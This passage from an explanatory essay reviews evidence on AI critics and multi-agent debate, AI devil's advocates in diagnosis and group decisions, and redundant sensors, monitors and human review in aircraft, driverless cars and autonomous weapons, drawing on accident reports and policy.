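If people and models both give in to bad objections, a critic is useful only when the judge can tell good objections from bad ones. In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal studied weaker models judging stronger ones on programming and logic puzzles. These judges could see the whole problem, unlike Khan and colleagues' judges. The stronger model wrote an answer and defended it. In the debate condition, a copy of that model also examined the answer and argued that it was right or wrong.

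Adding the critic raised the judge's macro-F1 score by 14 to 16 points in three of five model pairings and made almost no difference in the other two (−0.2 and +1.4 points). Macro-F1 gives equal weight to recognizing right and wrong answers, so a judge that approves everything scores badly. Most of the gain came from judges accepting fewer wrong answers.

Critics helped only when they were better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked their claims. In one success, the critic gave an example of an impossible request that a program would wrongly accept. The judge worked through the example and rejected the program. In one failure, the critic correctly pointed out that a program gave the wrong result when the input was zero. The judge dismissed the objection with high confidence, wrongly claiming that the program handled zero separately.

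Where debate helped, the benefit came mostly from the critic's first message. In those cases, judges who saw only that message reached the same verdict as judges who saw the full debate 94% to 99% of the time.

The evidence covers only five pairings, and one of the gains shrank when the researchers simplified the judge's instructions. Still, a hospital can test the two conditions before it buys an AI critic. It can run the critic on past cases to see whether the critic spots wrong answers better than the clinicians do, and it can watch whether clinicians check the objections. A clinician can check "this drug is unsafe with Tuesday's potassium result" against one line of the record, but "consider other causes" is too vague to check.

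### Debate against repeated sampling

Developers also use debate without a separate judge. Several copies of a model, or several different models, answer a question, read each other's reasoning, revise their answers and then vote. Early papers reported that this beat a single answer. But three models debating for three rounds produce nine answers, and a vote among nine answers produced without debate would also beat a single answer.

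*Beyond Symmetric Agents* (Ferreira, Liu and Zheng, 2026) tested debate more fairly by comparing it with a majority vote as well as a single answer, using 23 small, openly available models. Averaged over four sets of questions, a single answer was right 80.4% of the time, a debate 84.4% and a majority vote of nine separate answers 84.8%. The debate processed 3.4 times as much text as the vote. Teams of different models also did about one percentage point worse in debate than in a simple vote. Most of the apparent benefit of debate therefore comes from making more attempts.

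Other results point the same way or are worse for debate:

- Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Cost of Consensus*, compared teams of ten identical small models that debated with models that revised their own answers alone. Debate was no more accurate and used 2.1 to 3.4 times as much text. Models often dropped correct reasoning after reading what the others had written.
- *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025) reports that debate lowered accuracy on a set of common-sense questions every time, and that it could do so even when stronger models outnumbered weaker ones.
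- *Voting or Consensus?* (2025) found that additional rounds of debate made answers worse.
- In *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026), debate beat voting slightly on average, with many gains and losses cancelling out.

Most of these experiments used small models. Ferreira and colleagues chose them because the strongest models already answer such questions so well that debate has little left to improve. The results may therefore not hold for strong models on hard problems.

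A heated debate between models is also poor evidence that they disagree. In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, Qian (2026) told models to be friendly, neutral or hostile while discussing 50 opinion questions. Between 71% and 96% of replies expressed strong agreement under friendly instructions, compared with 10% to 19% under hostile ones. Yet in 92% to 97% of comparisons, a model ended the debate with the option it had chosen at the start. The questions had no right answers, so Qian could not measure accuracy. But when a clinician reads a heated exchange between two models, its tone may reflect the models' instructions more than any disagreement about the case.

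### Challengers in diagnostic panels

Some diagnostic systems have a model play the role of objector. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) describes Microsoft's MAI-DxO, in which one language model plays a panel of five doctors. One of them, "Dr. Challenger", acts as devil's advocate, pointing out contradictory evidence and proposing tests that could disprove the leading diagnosis. The others keep a ranked list of diagnoses, choose tests, control costs and check the output.

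Researchers tested the panel on 304 published cases in which it had to ask for each finding. With OpenAI's o3 model, the panel was right 81.9% of the time, compared with 78.6% for o3 alone, a difference that could be due to chance. The panel's tests clearly cost less, at $4,735 per case compared with $7,850. The panel significantly improved accuracy with most of the other models tested.

It is unclear how much of this came from the challenger, because no version of the panel left it out. Nori and colleagues credit the challenger partly because of cases they read in which the panel and o3 disagreed. But in their main example, a hospital patient who had drunk hand sanitizer, the possibility of a toxin was raised by "Dr. Hypothesis", who keeps the list of diagnoses, rather than by the challenger. The same model plays all five doctors, so the challenger probably shares many of the blind spots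 it is supposed to expose. Every patient in the test had a serious or unusual illness, so the experiment could not show whether the challenger's objections lead to needless tests in healthy people.

Lv, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Like a Clinician*, did measure the effect of debate separately. In their system, DxChain, one model argues for a doubtful diagnosis, another argues against it and a third decides. On 1,000 heart patients' records, the system identified the main diagnosis in 86.7% of cases without this debate and 86.3% with it. Debate slightly improved the match between the system's full list of diagnoses and each patient's record, raising one measure from 44.5 to 47.5 out of 100 and another from 53.6 to 55.0. The large gain in the main diagnosis, from 75.4% to 86.7%, came from an earlier step in which the system plans which findings to look for.

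### An AI devil's advocate in a group

An AI can also join a discussion among people. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026), 138 groups of three did a hiring task in an online chat, with the information split among members as in Schulz-Hardt and colleagues' experiment. With a language model taking part, 56.5% of groups agreed on the best candidate, compared with 32.6% without one. The model did not know which candidate was best.

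The model summarized the discussion, encouraged quiet members to speak and played devil's advocate, and no group received just one of these. The summaries and encouragement could have produced the whole gain by getting members to pool what they knew.

An AI advocate may also help group members who disagree with the majority. *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025) describes groups in which a junior member held a minority view. One junior member reported feeling less alone because of the AI's objections, but the juniors saw little effect on the final decision, and one doubted the effort was worthwhile.

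*Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026) describes a design with three conditions. Some groups chat without an AI, others have an AI that produces its own counterarguments, and in the third condition the member in the minority can also privately send the AI objections, which it presents as its own. Comparing the first two conditions would show what an AI's objections add. Comparing the last two would show whether it helps more to pass on the objections of someone who really disagrees, as the experiments on human dissent would predict.

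## Redundant sensors, software and operators in autonomous systems

A doctor can spend several minutes reading two AI systems' arguments, but a car approaching a pedestrian may have only two seconds to react. Engineers therefore build checks into the machine and decide in advance what it will do when the checks disagree. Investigators reconstruct crashes in far more detail than most medical errors, so official reports show how particular checks failed.

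### Voting among identical sensors

Suppose an aircraft has two speed sensors. If one shows 270 knots and the other 90, its computers can detect the disagreement but not which reading is wrong. With a third sensor, they can use the middle reading. If the three show 270, 272 and 90 knots, the middle reading is 270, so the faulty sensor has almost no effect on the result.

A majority vote among three sensors fails when two are wrong at once. If each sensor fails on one flight in 10,000 and the failures are independent, at least two will fail on about three flights in 100 million. But if 5% of each sensor's failures come from something that disables all three, such as ice or a shared design flaw, these common-cause failures will occur on five flights in a million, more than 150 times as often. Adding a fourth and fifth sensor of the same type would not change that rate.

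### Combining cameras, radar and lidar

Engineers reduce common-cause failures by using sensors that work in different ways. Cameras read signs and traffic lights but do badly in glare, darkness and fog. Radar measures distance and speed directly and works in the dark and in fog, but it gives a coarse picture and may not distinguish a stopped car from a bridge or a road sign. Lidar, which times reflected laser pulses, gives precise shapes and distances, though heavy rain, snow and fog degrade it.

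In sensor fusion, software merges the readings into one estimate, usually giving more weight to the more precise sensor. Suppose a camera puts a pedestrian 40 meters away with a typical error of 4 meters, and radar puts her at 36 meters with a typical error of 1 meter. Weighting each reading by 1 ÷ error² gives

(40 ÷ 16 + 36 ÷ 1) ÷ (1/16 + 1) = 36.2 meters

The typical error of the combined estimate is 0.97 meters, slightly better than radar alone.

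This calculation assumes that both sensors have measured the same thing. If the radar has picked up a metal sign at 20 meters, the formula gives 21.2 meters with the same small estimated error, so the result is overconfident. The software should therefore compare the readings before merging them. A gap of 4 meters is normal for these two sensors, but 20 meters is nearly five times their typical difference.

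### A simple monitor beside a complex controller

Engineers can also have a simple program, called a monitor, check a complex controller. The monitor tests whether each move the controller plans stays within fixed safe limits. If a move would break them, a simpler backup controller takes over. Engineers can test a small monitor much more thoroughly than a large controller, but a monitor that reads the same faulty sensor as the controller will approve the same mistake.

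The F-16 fighter has had a monitor of this kind since 2014. It predicts the aircraft's path, compares it with a terrain map and, if a crash is imminent, rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up. Its designers made it wait until the last moment because pilots would have switched off a system that kept interrupting low flying. The US Air Force credits it with saving more than ten pilots, some of whom had passed out. This is unusually direct evidence that a monitor prevented harm, since an unconscious pilot diving at the ground would almost certainly have died. However, the monitor was checking a person rather than an AI.

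Automatic emergency braking does a similar job in ordinary cars. In 2025, a partnership between carmakers and the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) reported that these systems roughly halved the rate at which cars ran into the vehicle in front.

### What the machine does when its checks disagree

| Response to a disagreement | Price |
|---|---|
| Brake if either sensor reports an obstacle | False braking, which can cause a rear-end crash |
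| Brake only if both report one | More missed obstacles |
| Hand control to a person | The person may not know what is happening |
| Shut the function down or stop | The machine may need the function, or may stop somewhere dangerous |

Suppose a car's camera and radar each miss one obstacle in 1,000, and each reports an obstacle that isn't there once every 10,000 miles. If the errors are independent and the car brakes when either sensor reports an obstacle, it misses one obstacle in a million but brakes unnecessarily twice every 10,000 miles. A million cars each driving 12,000 miles a year would brake unnecessarily 2.4 million times a year. If the car brakes only when both sensors report an obstacle, unnecessary braking almost disappears, but the car misses about two obstacles in 1,000.

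When an automated car asks its driver to take over, the United Nations regulation on automated lane keeping gives the driver at least ten seconds to respond before the car starts to stop by itself. At 130 kilometers an hour, the car travels about 360 meters in that time, so a handover can't help with an obstacle 50 meters ahead.

Stopping can also do harm. In San Francisco in October 2023, a human driver hit a woman and knocked her into the path of a driverless Cruise car, which braked but still hit her. The Cruise car's software misclassified the crash as a side impact, and the car began to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet.

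Remote staff who confirm a machine's decisions can become a common point of failure too. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, many of Waymo's driverless cars met dark traffic lights at the same time. According to Waymo, the cars could treat these junctions as four-way stops but sometimes asked staff for confirmation, and the surge of requests left some cars waiting in the road.

### Boeing 737 MAX: one sensor where two were available

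A Lion Air 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia in October 2018, killing 189 people, and an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed in March 2019, killing 157. On both flights, a program called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. MCAS was meant to act when the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, called the angle of attack, became too large. The aircraft had a sensor for this angle on each side of the nose, but MCAS used only one on each flight.

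Indonesian investigators found that the left sensor on the Lion Air flight read 21 degrees higher than the right. On the Ethiopian flight, the left sensor showed about 75 degrees while the right showed about 15. Comparing the two sensors would have exposed the fault on both flights. A warning that the sensors disagreed should have appeared in the cockpit, but on most MAX aircraft it didn't work, because Boeing's software had tied it to an optional gauge.

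Boeing's safety analysis treated the pilots as the backup, assuming that they would recognize an unwanted MCAS command and correct it within seconds. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) concluded in 2019 that Boeing's simulator tests had not reproduced the other alarms that a false reading would set off. The pilots in both accidents faced a stall warning and unreliable speed and altitude readings while MCAS kept pushing the nose down.

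In November 2020, the Federal Aviation Administration approved new software that compares the two sensors' readings and disables MCAS for the rest of the flight if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees. Two sensors are enough because the aircraft can fly safely without MCAS, so the computers don't need to work out which sensor is right. The software also limits how often MCAS can act and how far it can move the tail.

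After the first crash, an FAA analysis estimated that the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody fixed the problem. Official estimates of the harm a fix could prevent are rare. This one can't show how much of the benefit comes from the comparison, because the FAA also required the other changes and new pilot training.

### Air France 447: three speed probes of one type

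Air France Flight 447, an Airbus A330, crashed into the Atlantic on 1 June 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Its three speed probes were all the same model. According to the final report of France's accident investigation bureau, the BEA, ice crystals blocked them at high altitude and the speed readings were inconsistent for less than a minute.

The flight computers can reject one speed reading that disagrees with the other two and continue with those two. If the remaining readings also disagree, the computers cannot determine which to use. On Flight 447, the autopilot disconnected and the aircraft lost its automatic protection against stalling. The pilot at the controls pulled the nose up, the aircraft climbed and stalled, and it hit the water less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected.

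One of the aircraft's safeguards probably added to the confusion. The computers discarded angle-of-attack readings whenever the measured speed fell below 60 knots, because the readings are unreliable at that speed. This silenced the stall warning when the aircraft was most deeply stalled. When the pilot correctly lowered the nose, the speed rose and the warning sounded again.

The BEA also reviewed 13 earlier cases in which similar aircraft had lost reliable speed readings, and the crews kept control in all of them. Handing control back to the pilots therefore usually worked, but the crew of Flight 447 had received no training in handling unreliable speed readings at high altitude.

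After the accident, European regulators required airlines to replace this model and to fit another manufacturer's probes in at least two of the three positions. Using different designs makes it less likely that one flaw will disable all three, though severe enough icing could still do so.

### Uber in Tempe: the sensors saw her

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road. The car had cameras, radar and lidar, and a human operator sat behind the wheel. The NTSB's report gives the sequence:

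| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg, and the software labels her a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | The label switches between "vehicle" and "other" |
| 2.6 | The software labels her a bicycle |
| 1.5 | The label changes to "unknown" |
| 1.2 | The label returns to "bicycle", directly in the car's path |
| 0.2 | The car sounds an alert and begins to slow |
| 0.02 | The operator takes the steering wheel |

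Each time the software changed its label for Herzberg, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was moving across the road. The programmers also hadn't allowed for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. Different types of sensor could not correct either mistake, since all their readings went through the same software. The car relied on a single program, and Knight and Leveson found that even separately written programs can share faults.

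Once the software recognized the emergency, it delayed braking for one second. Uber had added this delay because the system produced false alarms, and the operator was supposed to step in if necessary. The car was traveling at about 43 mph. If it had braked hard 1.2 seconds before the crash, slowing by 7 meters per second every second, it would have hit Herzberg at about 15 mph instead of 39 mph.

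Uber had also disabled the Volvo's factory emergency braking while its own system was driving, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the crash with the factory system on. The car avoided Herzberg in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. Volvo has an interest in this result, but it fits the evidence that emergency braking prevents other kinds of crash.

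The last check was the operator, who had been looking at a phone. The NTSB found that she had looked away from the road for about a third of the trip. Emergencies were rare, and people are more likely to miss rare events, as radiologists do when screening for cancer. Uber had also cut the number of people in each test car from two to one. The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause and Uber's weak safety management as a contributing factor.

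### Patriot batteries in 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in March 2003, an American Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado jet, killing both crew members. The British inquiry found that the Patriot system had classified the Tornado as a missile that homes in on radars, because the jet's flight path matched overly broad criteria for such missiles.

The battery had a second check called identification friend or foe, in which a radio signal prompts a friendly aircraft's transponder to reply with a code. The Tornado did not reply. The inquiry thought the aircraft's transponder had probably lost power, and the battery also lacked the codes for one of the system's modes. A friendly aircraft with a broken transponder would fail to reply, just as an enemy missile would, so the lack of a reply was poor evidence that the object was hostile. The battery was also operating without its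 full communications equipment, which made it harder to compare its radar picture with others.

On 2 April, a Patriot missile shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. An operator had approved the launch, with about a minute to decide. His approval added little because nearly all of his information came from the system he was supposed to check.

The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that Patriot's operation was largely automatic and that the Army had trained operators to trust its software. The board also counted about 41,000 coalition flights and only nine enemy ballistic missile attacks. If the system had mistaken one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile, it would have raised about four false alarms alongside nine real warnings, so roughly three in ten missile warnings would have been about friendly aircraft. An operator who knew only that the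 system was 99.99% reliable with friendly aircraft would have been badly overconfident in those warnings.

### Driverless cars and insurance claims

The best data on driverless cars come from Waymo, whose cars use cameras, radar and lidar. A study by the insurer Swiss Re and Waymo, published in December 2024, covered 25.3 million miles. It found nine property damage claims and two injury claims, compared with 78 and 26 expected from human drivers over the same distance. The injury count is small, but the upper end of its 95% confidence range, about seven claims, is still well below 26.

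A 2025 paper compared Waymo's crash rates over 56.7 million driverless miles with those of human drivers in the same cities. Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes involving a suspected serious injury or death (95% confidence interval 39% to 99%). Waymo employees wrote the paper, but federal rules require companies to report such crashes, so outsiders can check the counts.

These results are good evidence that Waymo's cars cause fewer injuries than human drivers on the roads they use. They don't show how much of the difference comes from having several types of sensor, because Waymo's cars also follow detailed maps, operate only in areas that Waymo has chosen, and don't get drunk or tired. Comparing them with cars from a company that uses only cameras would not isolate the effect of the sensors, because the companies also differ in software, roads and human supervision. A more informative test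 would be to replay the same recorded journeys with the lidar or radar data removed and count the hazards the software misses.

### The dispute over camera-only driving

Tesla stopped fitting radar to new Model 3 and Model Y cars for North America in 2021 and relies on cameras for its driver assistance system, Full Self-Driving (Supervised). The driver must watch the road and be ready to take over.

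Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, has argued that radar and lidar make driving less safe because software then has to choose between conflicting readings. Disagreement between two sensors doesn't show which one is wrong, and a poor rule for choosing can cause false braking. Cameras are also cheap, and people drive mainly by sight.

But removing a sensor removes the evidence of a conflict without making the remaining sensor more accurate. Several cameras facing into low sun can all fail at once. People also crash in glare and fog, so comparing cameras with human eyes doesn't show that cameras are safe enough. False braking continued after Tesla removed radar. By February 2022, NHTSA had received 354 complaints in nine months about unexpected braking in Tesla's 2021 and 2022 models, although the complaints don't show whether the problem had become more or less common.

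In October 2024, NHTSA began investigating Full Self-Driving after four crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust, one of which killed a pedestrian. In March 2026, it upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, a more detailed stage that can lead to a recall. Its preliminary concern is that the software meant to detect poor camera visibility did not recognize the conditions or warn drivers in time. A separate NHTSA investigation, opened in October 2025, concerns traffic violations such as running red lights.

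The visibility investigation is the more relevant one, since it concerns a failure that several cameras can share, but it doesn't establish that cars need radar or lidar. Tesla could make the software hand over or slow down earlier when its cameras can't see well, though this would mean more interruptions. The crashes also don't show how often more sensors would have prevented them.

### Independent assessment under UL 4600

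Road testing can't establish safety before release, because serious crashes are too rare. In 2013, about 1.09 people died on American roads for every 100 million miles driven. Researchers at RAND calculated in 2016 that a company would need to drive about 275 million miles without a death (3 ÷ 1.09 × 100 million) to show with 95% confidence that its cars have no higher a death rate. It would have to start again after a major change to the software.

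UL 4600, a voluntary American standard for autonomous products first published in 2020, requires developers to write a safety case, which is an argument that the product is safe enough, with evidence for each step. For instance, a developer who claims that a car will stop for pedestrians would have to explain what happens at night, when a camera is dirty, or when the software changes how it classifies an object. The standard lists many such hazards but doesn't prescribe particular sensors or a pass mark for road tests.

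An assessor independent of the development team has to review the safety case. The assessor can work for the same company, so the company's interest in launching may still influence the review. Developers also have to track safety indicators after release, which can show when an assumption in the safety case was wrong.

A review of this kind would probably have raised questions about Uber's one-second delay and its treatment of pedestrians, although this judgment benefits from hindsight. No published comparison shows that products assessed under UL 4600 have fewer accidents than similar unassessed products.

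### Senior review of autonomous weapons

American policy on autonomous weapons requires approval by senior officials as well as testing. The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that an operator has selected.

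The directive requires realistic testing of both types, including against an enemy who takes countermeasures. After a change to the software, testers must confirm that it has not weakened critical safety features. Autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. Before fielding, the officials have to verify, among other things, that:

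- operators can exercise appropriate judgment over the use of force and understand the system's limits;
- tests under realistic conditions match the possible consequences of an unintended attack;
- developers can reprogram the system quickly if it behaves unexpectedly;
- someone is monitoring for changes in its surroundings, data or use that could cause failures.

The directive also requires a new senior review when a modified weapon's algorithms, targets or environment differ substantially from those already approved. This addresses a problem that arose with MCAS. During development, Boeing increased how far the program could move the tail in one activation from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees, and an international panel later found that the FAA had not fully understood the system it was certifying.

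Semi-autonomous weapons don't need senior review, and neither do supervised systems that defend bases or crewed vehicles against sudden or mass attacks, provided that the targets are objects such as missiles and not people. A Patriot battery defending a base would probably be exempt under either heading. The testing rules would still apply, but senior officials would not have to examine whether its operators could exercise judgment, which was the weakness in 2003. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can also waive senior review for urgent military need.

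Outsiders know so little about the process that it is difficult to tell how well it works. Human Rights Watch (2023) cites a Pentagon spokesperson's reported statement in 2019 that no weapon had yet been required to go through senior review. According to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026), the department has disclosed little about how it has applied the directive.

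The rules may also be changing. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it annually. The House Armed Services Committee's version of the annual defense bill would extend the directive to mission planning, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*.

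### Faster approval and fewer reviewers

Other Pentagon policies are moving toward less human confirmation. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, describes a revised targeting doctrine that anticipates systems in which AI initiates actions and people monitor them. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* calls this "human on the loop", because the operator can stop an attack but does not start it. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. A person who only monitors has the same job as Uber's operator, with even less time to intervene if the weapon is defending against a missile.

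Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has also ordered faster approval of weapons that shoot down drones. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, his September memo bars the services from repeating a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk. Legal reviews should take no more than ten days, and officials must use existing test results from other agencies. Vincent (2026) reports in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* that Hegseth issued a corrected copy in November.

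There is a good case for cutting some duplicate testing. Soldiers can die waiting for a counter-drone weapon that would have protected them, and a second review that uses the same method as the first may find nothing new. But if every service relies on one test, a flaw in that test affects them all. The Pentagon could avoid much of the duplication and keep an independent check by having the second reviewer test different conditions.

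The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in October 2026 on how the Pentagon applies its principles for responsible AI. The directive requires AI in weapons to follow the department's strategy for putting those principles into practice. According to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026), the division in charge had filled three of its ten posts by February, and 29 of the strategy's 64 planned efforts were incomplete in April. A council for sharing advice did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025.

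The GAO also surveyed officials from ten AI projects, including weapons and tools for identifying targets. Six said their teams had identified risks in operational use, and three did not know whether anyone would continue to monitor the system after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Ten projects out of more than 300 is a small sample, and some were at an early stage. The identified risks may be a good sign, since a team has to find a risk before it can reduce it. The doubts about monitoring are more worrying, because developers rely on monitoring to find problems that tests missed.

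### Evidence that review prevents accidents

The 737 MAX passed an extensive review with a fatal flaw. This doesn't show that review is useless, because flaws that reviewers find and fix before release never appear in accident reports, so accident counts understate the value of review. Counting every fault that reviewers find would overstate it, since many of those faults would never have hurt anyone.

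To test whether review works, an agency could borrow from red-teaming and plant known faults in a safety case or a simulated system, such as a program that reads only one of two sensors. It could then count how many faults the reviewers find and how many the developers fix. This would be a better test than comparing reviewed systems with unreviewed ones, because organizations tend to give their most dangerous systems the most scrutiny. Estimating the harm prevented would also require knowing how often each fault would have caused an accident in service. The FAA made an estimate of that kind for the 737 MAX only after the first crash had shown what to look for.
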